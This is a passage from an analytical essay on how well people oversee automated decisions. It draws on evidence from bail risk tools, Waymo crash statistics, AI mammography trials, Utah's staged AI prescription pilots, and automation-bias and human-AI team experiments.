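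That is good evidence against assuming that an experienced professional will beat a formula. But the gap was modest and many studies ended in a rough tie, so it is only weak evidence that a given formula will beat a given professional. Clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person, which suggests that extra information can mislead people as well as help them.

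*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares judges' bail decisions with the predictions of a model trained on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. Selective labels complicate the comparison, because the data include outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. One of the paper's methods for handling this problem uses differences in strictness among judges who see similar defendants.

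In a hypothetical example, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss their court date. A strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss it. The model then picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to hold. If seven of those ten missed court, the remaining 80 include only 11 who did, compared with the strict judge's 14. The model has therefore chosen better than the strict judge, and the comparison uses only defendants whose outcomes are known.

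In their simulation, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people than judges did, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. By crime they mainly meant missed court dates, since New York judges were supposed to consider only the risk of flight. They also found reductions in violent crime, and reported that the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. No court had used the model, so these gains had not been tested in practice.

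The result doesn't carry over to every tool or court. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that replacing the judge with a risk score or a language model would have led to worse decisions. The score used only age and nine facts about criminal history, so it was much cruder than the New York model. The language model's poor result is a reason not to assume that a general-purpose system can decide bail. But it comes from one county, and newer models may do better or worse.

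### Driverless cars

Crash rates are easier to compare than bail decisions, which require estimating what jailed defendants would have done if released. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its cars' crash rates alongside those of human drivers in the same areas. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, and 95% fewer causing death or serious injury, than average human drivers would have over the same distance.

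The second figure is based on about three crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be from roughly 85% to 99%, though even the low end would be a large improvement. Deaths alone are too rare for a useful comparison. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect average drivers to have only about three fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has covered.

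Waymo's results also vary by city. The table gives crashes with a reported injury per million miles.

| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Most of the variation between cities comes from differences in human crash rates. If people in San Francisco crashed as rarely as people in Phoenix, the same Waymo record would be a 66% reduction instead of 90%. This doesn't make the San Francisco figure wrong, since Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of a city where its cars drive most, and those may be harder to drive in. But it would be a mistake to promise another city a 90% reduction.

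The human drivers in these figures include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo says it includes them to measure how its cars change the current situation. It also points out that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. All drivers are a reasonable baseline for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a different baseline, for which Waymo says no public data exist.

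*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) similarly notes that companies' safety claims generally use average driving as the baseline, not comparable drivers or cars. A tougher baseline sometimes makes little difference. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 92% fewer injury claims than for all drivers and 90% fewer than for people in the newest cars, though that second group can still include drunk drivers.

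Waymo has to report even minor contact, while many people never tell the police about a crash. The company therefore raises the human injury crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that US officials estimate go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human rate for serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

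Empty cars further complicate the comparison, because a taxi on its way to collect someone can't injure its own passengers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes of driverless cars from several companies with police-reported human crashes. Above a certain severity, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human crashes. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars probably don't explain most of Waymo's result, because crashes that set off an airbag, which depend less on who is on board, also fell by 82%.

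The reductions also differ by type of crash. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers, but 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169 expected. In many of the rear-end crashes, the other driver probably hit the Waymo. Jang found that driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often. Driverless cars may contribute to some of these collisions by braking abruptly, though Jang's data don't show this.

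Waymo also reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists, so the improvement doesn't seem to put vulnerable road users at greater risk.

These figures all come from Waymo, which has an obvious interest in them, but outsiders can check the crash reports that federal rules require. Waymo's researchers have also published their method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). According to Jang, a more independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. This reduction is smaller than those in Waymo's headline figures, partly because it includes less serious crashes.

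These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than average drivers on the city streets where they operate. They are much weaker evidence about snow, which those cities hardly get, or freeways, which the human benchmark leaves out, and they provide almost no evidence about other companies' cars. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average driver.

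### Breast cancer screening

In medicine, the best recent results often come from doctors and machines working together. In about 2022, Debevoise & Plimpton reported that doctors miss between 15% and 35% of breast cancers on mammograms, and that software alone often did worse. The firm also described a study in which a warning prompted radiologists to look again if they called a mammogram normal after the software had confidently flagged it as cancer. This combined process reduced both missed cancers and false alarms.

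A larger trial in Sweden, MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with software. The software estimated the risk of cancer, sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. In 2025 Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported that screening with software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% and 1.4%, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do.

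Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always better. The team therefore followed the women for two years and counted the cancers that turned up between screenings, many of which the screening had missed. Results published in 2026 showed 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could easily be chance, but the results make it unlikely that saving time caused many cancers to be missed.

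Public bodies and a cancer charity paid for the trial, so its funding raises fewer doubts than a manufacturer's would. The trial is still poor evidence for letting the software decide alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram and decided whether to call the woman back. The results may not carry over to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, leaving no second reader for the software to replace.

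### Letting a machine act alone in stages

An agency can have people check a machine's early decisions and phase out those checks as evidence accumulates, instead of relying on studies from elsewhere. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using an AI system to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The system can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

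The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages of doctors' checks on prescription renewals issued by an automated system. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and doctors check every one afterwards. After that, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. At every stage, the system passes complicated cases to a doctor, and patients can ask for a doctor at any time.

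Results from the first five months appeared in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system referred the other 28% to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the decisions, though the state has begun an independent review.

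The first doctor approved 91% of the recommended renewals. A second doctor reviewed the rest, which raised the share approved by at least one doctor to 97%. This procedure could only raise the rate, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. If a second doctor had reviewed those and rejected 5% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 86% of the recommended renewals. The doctors also relied on the information that the AI had gathered, so they could miss a side effect that it hadn't asked about.

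After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated the cases where its doctors disagreed with the system as minor-to-moderate risk at most. But a doctor had to authorise every prescription, so the absence of incidents shows only that the AI and the doctors were safe together.

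Rare, dangerous errors could get through all these checks. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, the first 250 would have a 78% chance of including none, and the first 1,250 would have a 29% chance. The later sampling would leave at least nine in ten renewals unchecked.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since set numerical pass marks for a second company, Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. Legion's system passes only if doctors agree with it on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Companies can propose benchmarks, but the state must approve them and publishes the result, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

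The first mark allows at most four disagreements. A system that doctors disagreed with 3% of the time would still pass it about one time in eight, but would almost certainly fail the second stage, which allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000. The second stage is therefore a much better test, although by then patients will already be receiving drugs that no doctor has checked. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of either mark.

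The stages are also useful only if the company follows them and keeps using the system it tested. Fierce Healthcare reported in August that Doctronic would check only 10% of cases in its second stage, while the agreement calls for checking all 1,000. The state can amend the agreement in writing. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told the outlet that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That might help patients whose renewals it needlessly delays, but a more permissive system needs new tests because the old results came from a more cautious one.

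So far the state seems to be in no hurry. The Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every Doctronic renewal. A newer pilot by Nolla Health, which lets software prescribe acne creams, has shorter stages. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors check the first 100 patients' prescriptions beforehand and the next 400 patients' afterwards. Fewer checks seem reasonable when the most likely harm is dry skin. A doctor chosen by the state's medical licensing board oversees the checks.

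None of these pass marks directly tests whether the machine errs less than a doctor. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI and a clinician gave the same top diagnosis 81% of the time. When they differed, expert reviewers judged the AI better in 36.1% of cases, but that figure means little without the share in which they judged the clinician better. Two of the study's authors also founded Doctronic.

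Utah could learn more by having two doctors separately decide a sample of renewal requests without seeing the AI's answers. If the doctors disagreed with each other on 9% of requests, a machine that disagreed with them equally often would agree with a doctor about as often as another doctor does, and a 98% pass mark would exclude most doctors. If the doctors disagreed on only 2%, the same machine would be much less consistent with them than they are with each other. Finding out who was right would still require following up the patients.

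## Controlled experiments on people who check machines

Utah's doctors can disagree with a machine for months without anyone knowing whether the doctors were right. Laboratory researchers avoid this problem by choosing cases whose correct answers they already know, so they can measure both the catch rate and the false override rate.

### A cockpit with an unreliable assistant

Much of the early work took place in flight simulators. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers warned this half that the aid sometimes failed but the gauges and the map never did.

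The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also obeyed 65% of the wrong instructions, although their instruments showed the errors, and only one student disobeyed all six.

The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they didn't think it was infallible. On average, they guessed that it was about 82% reliable, below the true figure of 94%.

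The students with the aid still did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the students without it, because the aid helped them with the 88 events it got right. But a student who obeyed the aid every time would have scored 88, so checking the gauges and maps gained the students less than one event in 100. They caught nearly half of the aid's 12 errors but lost almost as many points on events it had announced correctly, though some of these losses were probably slips, not deliberate overrides.

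Professionals can make the same mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. They could have checked five other indicators of a fire, and they later said the warning alone wasn't enough evidence. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong recommendations made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their experience.

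People can follow a wrong instruction because they don't look at the other evidence, because they look at that evidence and dismiss it, or because they look without taking it in. An agency that requires its reviewers to open every file prevents only the first of these errors.

Later experiments used risk scores like those judges see. In-Mind cites a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen as evidence that people overseeing a risk-scoring tool sometimes introduce errors into accurate or fair outputs. Green reviewed the wider research in 2022 and concluded that the vast majority of it suggests people can't reliably do what oversight policies require.

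### Pooling 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of such experiments. They searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126 papers. They kept the 74 that met their criteria, chiefly that a paper reported how well people alone, the machine alone, and the two together performed. Those papers contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

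The experiments measured success in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is ten percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

People who worked with a machine did better than people who worked alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the machine alone, whichever was better.

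| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Machine better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

One of the studies they included shows the difference between the second and third rows. It used the same set-up for several tasks, with a machine that was right 73% of the time. People spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the machine's help, so their overrides lost four more correct answers per 100 than they gained. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the machine, 17 points better than the machine alone.

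The machine made equally many errors in both tasks, so the difference must come from how well people could tell which answers were wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than a machine at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. Their explanation fits these two tasks, although they didn't test it directly.

The overall average of −0.23 therefore depends on how often researchers chose tasks that favoured the machine, so an agency can't use it to predict its own results. The baseline is also demanding, because researchers pick the better performer, human or machine, after the results are in. An agency that doesn't yet know whether its machine or its officials are better might reasonably prefer a combination that does nearly as well as whichever is better.

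In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Only three experiments gave people and machines separate parts of the task in advance, as grant-only automation does. In those three, the combination did slightly better than either alone, but they provided only four comparisons, far too few to draw a conclusion.

Journals may prefer studies in which people and machines work well together. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of this bias in the comparisons with people alone, so the 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs in the comparisons with whichever did better alone, the person or the machine. Any bias they missed there would have made the result look better than it really is.

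### Newer machines, similar results

Most of the machines in those experiments were simple by current standards. In October 2026 the same team released a preprint on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, and the agents repeat the search as new studies appear. The first release covers 420 papers, nearly all of which were not in the earlier review.

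People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers still don't test the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 when eight unusual experiments are left out.

The most encouraging finding in the 2024 review is less secure, however. People who were better than the machine still gained from its help in the older experiments, but in the newer ones people gained by a wide margin when the AI was stronger and not when they were.

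Some of the extracted numbers may also be wrong. An auditing agent built on a different company's model rechecked the effect sizes from 30 papers and found no errors, but up to about 10% of papers could still contain a mistake (by the rule of three, 3/30). Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers themselves at each stage, and they describe this as a sanity check, not a formal test.

### Letting people adjust a forecast

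People sometimes refuse to use a machine that would help them, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts. This finding seems to support allowing override, though it leaves open whether the adjustments improve the forecasts.

Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested both points with 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, and summarised the results in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. The students used short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could get advice from a statistical model built by Dietvorst's team or from other people. The model and the people gave almost identical estimates, and the students knew that both sources were equally accurate on average.

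When the students had to accept the advice unchanged, 66% chose the model. When they could adjust it, the share rose by seven percentage points, and they felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, though for predictions based on the model's advice, the loss was small enough to be due to chance. The students were less likely to adjust advice that was badly wrong than advice that was slightly wrong, and when they did adjust badly wrong advice, they changed it by less.

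The students corrected small errors and left large ones, perhaps because they had little chance of spotting the large ones. A model makes its worst errors about people who differ from what their profile suggests, such as someone who looks like a weak student on paper but is brilliant at maths. The students had only the profile, so the same facts would have misled them.

### Doubting an accusation

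Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether short personal accounts of events such as operations and car accidents were true. Half of the accounts each person judged were lies. Next to each account, participants saw a fictitious lie detector's verdict on a scale from certain lie to certain truth. The verdicts were right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others.

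The researchers measured performance by the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher truthfulness score than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The good detector scored 0.90 alone, while people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. People who saw the poor detector's verdicts scored 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the detector alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

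Nobody in the experiment judged the accounts without a detector. Other research finds that laypeople do no better than chance at spotting lies, so the good detector probably helped these participants a lot. They would have done even better by copying its verdicts. In a 2021 experiment that Loconte and colleagues describe, people lowered accuracy more. The detector was right 69% of the time, but people who could overrule or adjust its verdicts reduced accuracy to chance.

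Participants were especially reluctant to accept the detector's accusations. When it called an account a lie, they moved the score an average of 19 points towards truth on a 100-point scale. When it called an account true, they moved the score only five points towards a lie. A sensible reluctance to call an honest person a liar might explain this difference, but leniency alone would not explain why true accounts ranked above lies less often. Raising every account's score by ten points would have left the ranking unchanged, so participants must also have become worse at telling true accounts from lies.

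The higher the detector's confidence in an accusation, the further people moved away from it. This may be partly an effect of the scale, since a score at the end can move in only one direction. Loconte and colleagues also assigned the detector's confidence at random, so a high-confidence accusation was no more likely to be right than a low-confidence one. The experiment therefore can't show how much people would lose by rejecting high-confidence verdicts from a detector whose confidence reflected its accuracy.

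### Correcting a machine that discriminates

An agency may want reviewers mainly to stop a machine from treating some groups unfairly. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether reviewers would do this.

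First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could return or keep money that someone had lent them. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed.

Some of the professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who saw the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

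The warning doesn't seem to have helped, because the professionals followed the two models equally often. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it turned into a preference for men. The generic model also led the professionals to discriminate against Italians.

Yet they didn't follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The professionals often overrode the fair model to choose the kind of applicant they already preferred. A machine can evidently make a reviewer's decisions more discriminatory even if she ignores it most of the time.

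The pay may also have mattered. In the researchers' checks, the generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones, about 92% compared with 85%. Someone who wanted to earn as much as possible therefore had a reason to follow the generic model even though it discriminated, as a bank employee with a lending target might. The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. Reviewers with different instructions, or with pay that didn't depend on performance, might have resisted the model more.

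### Do the remedies work?

A popular remedy is to show people the basis for a machine's predictions. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* summarises a 2024 experiment by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl in which an AI system predicted from short biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Participants saw which words each prediction was based on and decided whether to override it. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override when the words concerned gender, like "she", than when they were relevant to the job, like "research". But those overrides were no more accurate than the others. The use of a word like "she" is a good reason to be suspicious of the system, but the prediction may still be correct.

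The two reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues differ on whether explanations help. The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 review, people gained more from AI, compared with working alone, when it explained its output. If the AI is usually better than the people using it, explanations could produce this gain by persuading them to follow it more often, without helping them catch its errors.

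Reviewers who record their own answer before seeing the machine's still have to decide which to accept when the two differ. In the hotel review task, people were right 55% of the time and the machine 73%. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 48 reviews in 100, and the machine would be right about 33 of those and the person about 15. Recording an answer first would show the person which reviews to recheck, but not which of the machine's answers to override.

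A different kind of reflection may reduce bias. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington hiring experiment in which bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal their unconscious biases. The reduction seems modest, though the test is cheap to run.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots in a simulator and found that holding them accountable for their decisions had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots are also the ones who feel responsible. If so, an agency would do better to hire careful people than to impose accountability.

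The same pilots tended to "remember" indicators that they had expected but that hadn't been there. This is a problem for agencies that rely on reviewers' notes. An official could write in good faith that she checked a claimant's address when she had only assumed it was right, so an auditor should occasionally look for the evidence itself.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow a machine's wrong instructions, but no better at noticing events the machine had failed to announce. Adding a second crew member didn't help with either problem. In a benefits office, an official who has learned to doubt the machine's fraud flags may still overlook mistakes in the claims it doesn't flag.

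The remaining option is to insert deliberate errors. Laboratory work on how automation bias develops offers some support, since it suggests that seeing a machine fail affects people more strongly than seeing it work. But the students in the flight simulator met 12 failures in 100 events, rated the aid as less reliable than it was, and still obeyed most of its wrong instructions. The errors may help more if someone tells reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained that they got no feedback on their own decisions or the machine's. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of that study, recommends giving reviewers data on their performance, but the experiment didn't test this.

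Even if inserted errors don't keep reviewers alert, they make the catch rate easy to measure, because the manager knows which errors she inserted. If she inserts 20 errors among 1,000 decisions and a reviewer catches 12, the estimated catch rate is 60%, although with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The inserted errors have to resemble the machine's real ones, because a reviewer who spots a claimant born in 1850 may still miss a plausible but wrong income figure. Someone must also remove any inserted errors the reviewer misses before they affect a real claimant.

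### From the laboratory to the office

Experimenters need machines that err often, because if a machine errs in 1% of cases, participants have to make about 10,000 decisions to see 100 errors. The aid in the flight simulator therefore failed on 12% of events, and the machine in the hotel review task was wrong 27% of the time. Both the catch rate and the false override rate may be lower with a machine that errs once in 200 cases, so an agency has to measure them on its own cases.

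Participants also usually see only the same profile, picture or text as the machine. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre thought their main advantage was in judging an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities. They may be overconfident about that, but an experiment that describes each applicant with only six facts cannot test it.

It is harder to say how the low stakes affect the results. Participants in the lie detection experiment earned £1.80 and spent about 49 seconds on each account, and their judgments had no legal consequences. A case worker has more reason to be careful, but she may also have a backlog, a target and a manager who dislikes overrides. She will also use the same machine for years, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether she would learn where it fails or stop paying attention.

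Experts may not do much better than volunteers. The pilots and the bank staff were professionals, and they also made serious mistakes. But in the 2026 review, people recruited through online crowdwork sites benefited less from AI than other participants did, so experiments that rely on them may understate what professionals could gain.

Most of the experiments score people by their overall accuracy, which gives a rare disaster the same weight as any other error. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that keeping a person in the process may be worthwhile if she prevents a few very harmful mistakes, even if she lowers average accuracy. To test this, researchers would have to include enough of those mistakes to measure how often people prevent them.

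In these experiments, nobody affected by a decision could object to it, so the results apply most directly to officials who monitor a stream of decisions and much less to those who hear appeals.

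## Studies of overrides in working institutions

Judges who set bail using a risk score spend years checking a machine's output as part of their job. Their mistakes matter more than those of a volunteer in an experiment, because they can wrongly jail a defendant or release one who commits a crime. But researchers who study these judges can't choose cases with known correct answers, as experimenters can.

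### Judges and an algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where 62 judges decided 37,855 bail cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant would miss court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A points system produced the scores from facts such as the defendant's age, criminal record and current charges. The report also recommended detention for the defendants with the highest risk of a new arrest, about 16% of the total, and release for the rest.

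The judges could override the tool's recommendation for any reason. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. In every 1,000 cases, they released about 86 people whom the tool had recommended detaining and detained about 101 whom it had recommended releasing. They detained 17% of defendants, almost the same share as the tool recommended, so their disagreement was mostly over whom to detain rather than how many.

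Individual judges differed much more in how many people they released. This makes their skill hard to compare, because a judge who releases only the safest defendants may see little misconduct (missing court or being arrested again before the case ends) even if she is bad at close calls. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency can't explain a gap between them. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 136 of them (17%) commit misconduct. The algorithm ranks the same 1,000 people by predicted risk and releases the 800 with the lowest. If 112 of those (14%) would commit misconduct, the judge has done worse by three percentage points.

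The judge will have jailed some of the 800 defendants the algorithm would release, so their outcomes are missing, which is the selective labels problem again. Angelova and colleagues estimate these outcomes from the results of other judges. The court rotates its judges through shifts, so chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets, and all the judges see similar people. Some judges release nearly everyone whose score is below a given cut-off, so their results approximate how that whole group behaves when free. The researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate for the group, fit a line, and extend it to the point where a judge would release everybody. They repeat this for a series of cut-offs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate they need.

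On this measure, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the version since published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, but the uncertainty range for that figure is wide, from about 42% to 97%.

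The random comparison follows from another result. The misconduct rate among the people whom judges released was 15.9%, and Angelova and colleagues estimate that it would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, so the judges were on average jailing safer people than they released. This conclusion is uncertain because a true rate two points higher for releasing everyone is within the margin of error. At that rate, about 21% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, and the judges would on average have been jailing riskier people than they released.

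The main finding depends much less on extending the line correctly. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests for violence, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so the judges weren't simply accepting more missed court dates to prevent the most serious crimes. A concern for racial fairness doesn't explain the results either. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm would have, but more accurate judges also tended to be fairer.

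### What the better judges knew

The better judges and the others overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar points on the risk scale, and for defendants who looked much the same on the facts that the algorithm used. Judges who had worked in law enforcement were about 25 percentage points less likely to belong to the better group. No other trait predicted which judges were better, including years of experience, political party and a law degree.

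Angelova and colleagues think the difference lay in private information. To test this, they built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from only the facts the algorithm had. A judge who applied the same habits to the same facts every time would do about as well as the model of her decisions. The better judges did better than their model and the other judges did worse than theirs, so the better judges tended to have a good reason when they departed from their usual pattern.

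The "better" group in this part of the study includes every judge with an estimated chance of more than one in ten of doing at least as well as the algorithm. It is larger than the 10% who beat the algorithm, and some of its members probably did worse than the algorithm. The differences between the groups are therefore only suggestive, but they are consistent with each other.

The weaker judges were less likely to release someone who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were more willing than the better judges to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict it. After police arrested an unrelated defendant for a serious violent crime while he was out on bail, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed.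 Misconduct among those the weaker judges released did not detectably fall. Judges may feel that such news gives them information the algorithm lacks, but they learn almost nothing from it about the defendant in front of them.

When the researchers surveyed 28 of the judges about how they set money bail, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, and less on race. Their decisions showed a similar pattern, in that they required money less often than the weaker judges and more often required drug or alcohol treatment or pretrial supervision.

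The better judges may have lowered the misconduct rate partly by ordering treatment, rather than by predicting more accurately. A defendant who gets treatment for a drug problem may turn up to court because of it. The public benefits either way, but if treatment explains much of the difference, giving the algorithm the better judges' information would not reproduce their results unless somebody also ordered the treatment.

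### A county where the score did worse

Ben-Michael and colleagues reached a nearly opposite conclusion in their randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Their results are interim because they cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The judge saw the tool's recommendation in some cases but not in others, and either required cash bail or released the defendant on a signature.

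The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it, but the share of wrong decisions didn't detectably change. The judge's overrides didn't reliably correct the tool's mistakes. Still, replacing the judge with the tool would have led to cash bail for more people who would not have been arrested again if released on a signature. Llama 3, a general-purpose language model given the same facts as the tool, was also too harsh. Neither the tool nor Llama 3 was clearly better or worse than the judge at avoiding releases that ended in a new arrest.

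Whether the tool did worse than the judge overall depends on how bad needless cash bail is compared with a release that ends in a new arrest. The judge's decisions were clearly better if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad. If the two are equally bad, the trial doesn't settle the question, though the tool did significantly worse for non-white defendants. The tool was not clearly better than the judge at any weighting of the two errors from 100:1 to 1:100.

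### Why the two bail studies clash

The tools themselves may account for some of the difference. The mid-Atlantic city built its tool from data on its own defendants and updated it several times. The tool's scores predicted misconduct nearly as well as a more complex machine-learning model did. Judges would look better when compared with a tool that fit the local population less well. But both tools are simple points systems that rely heavily on criminal history, so I would be surprised if this explained the whole difference.

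The studies also count errors differently. Angelova and colleagues hold the number of releases fixed and ask who picks the right people to release. Ben-Michael and colleagues test the tool's actual recommendations, including how many people it would hold to cash bail. To see how much this matters, suppose that 250 of 1,000 defendants would be arrested again if released on a signature.
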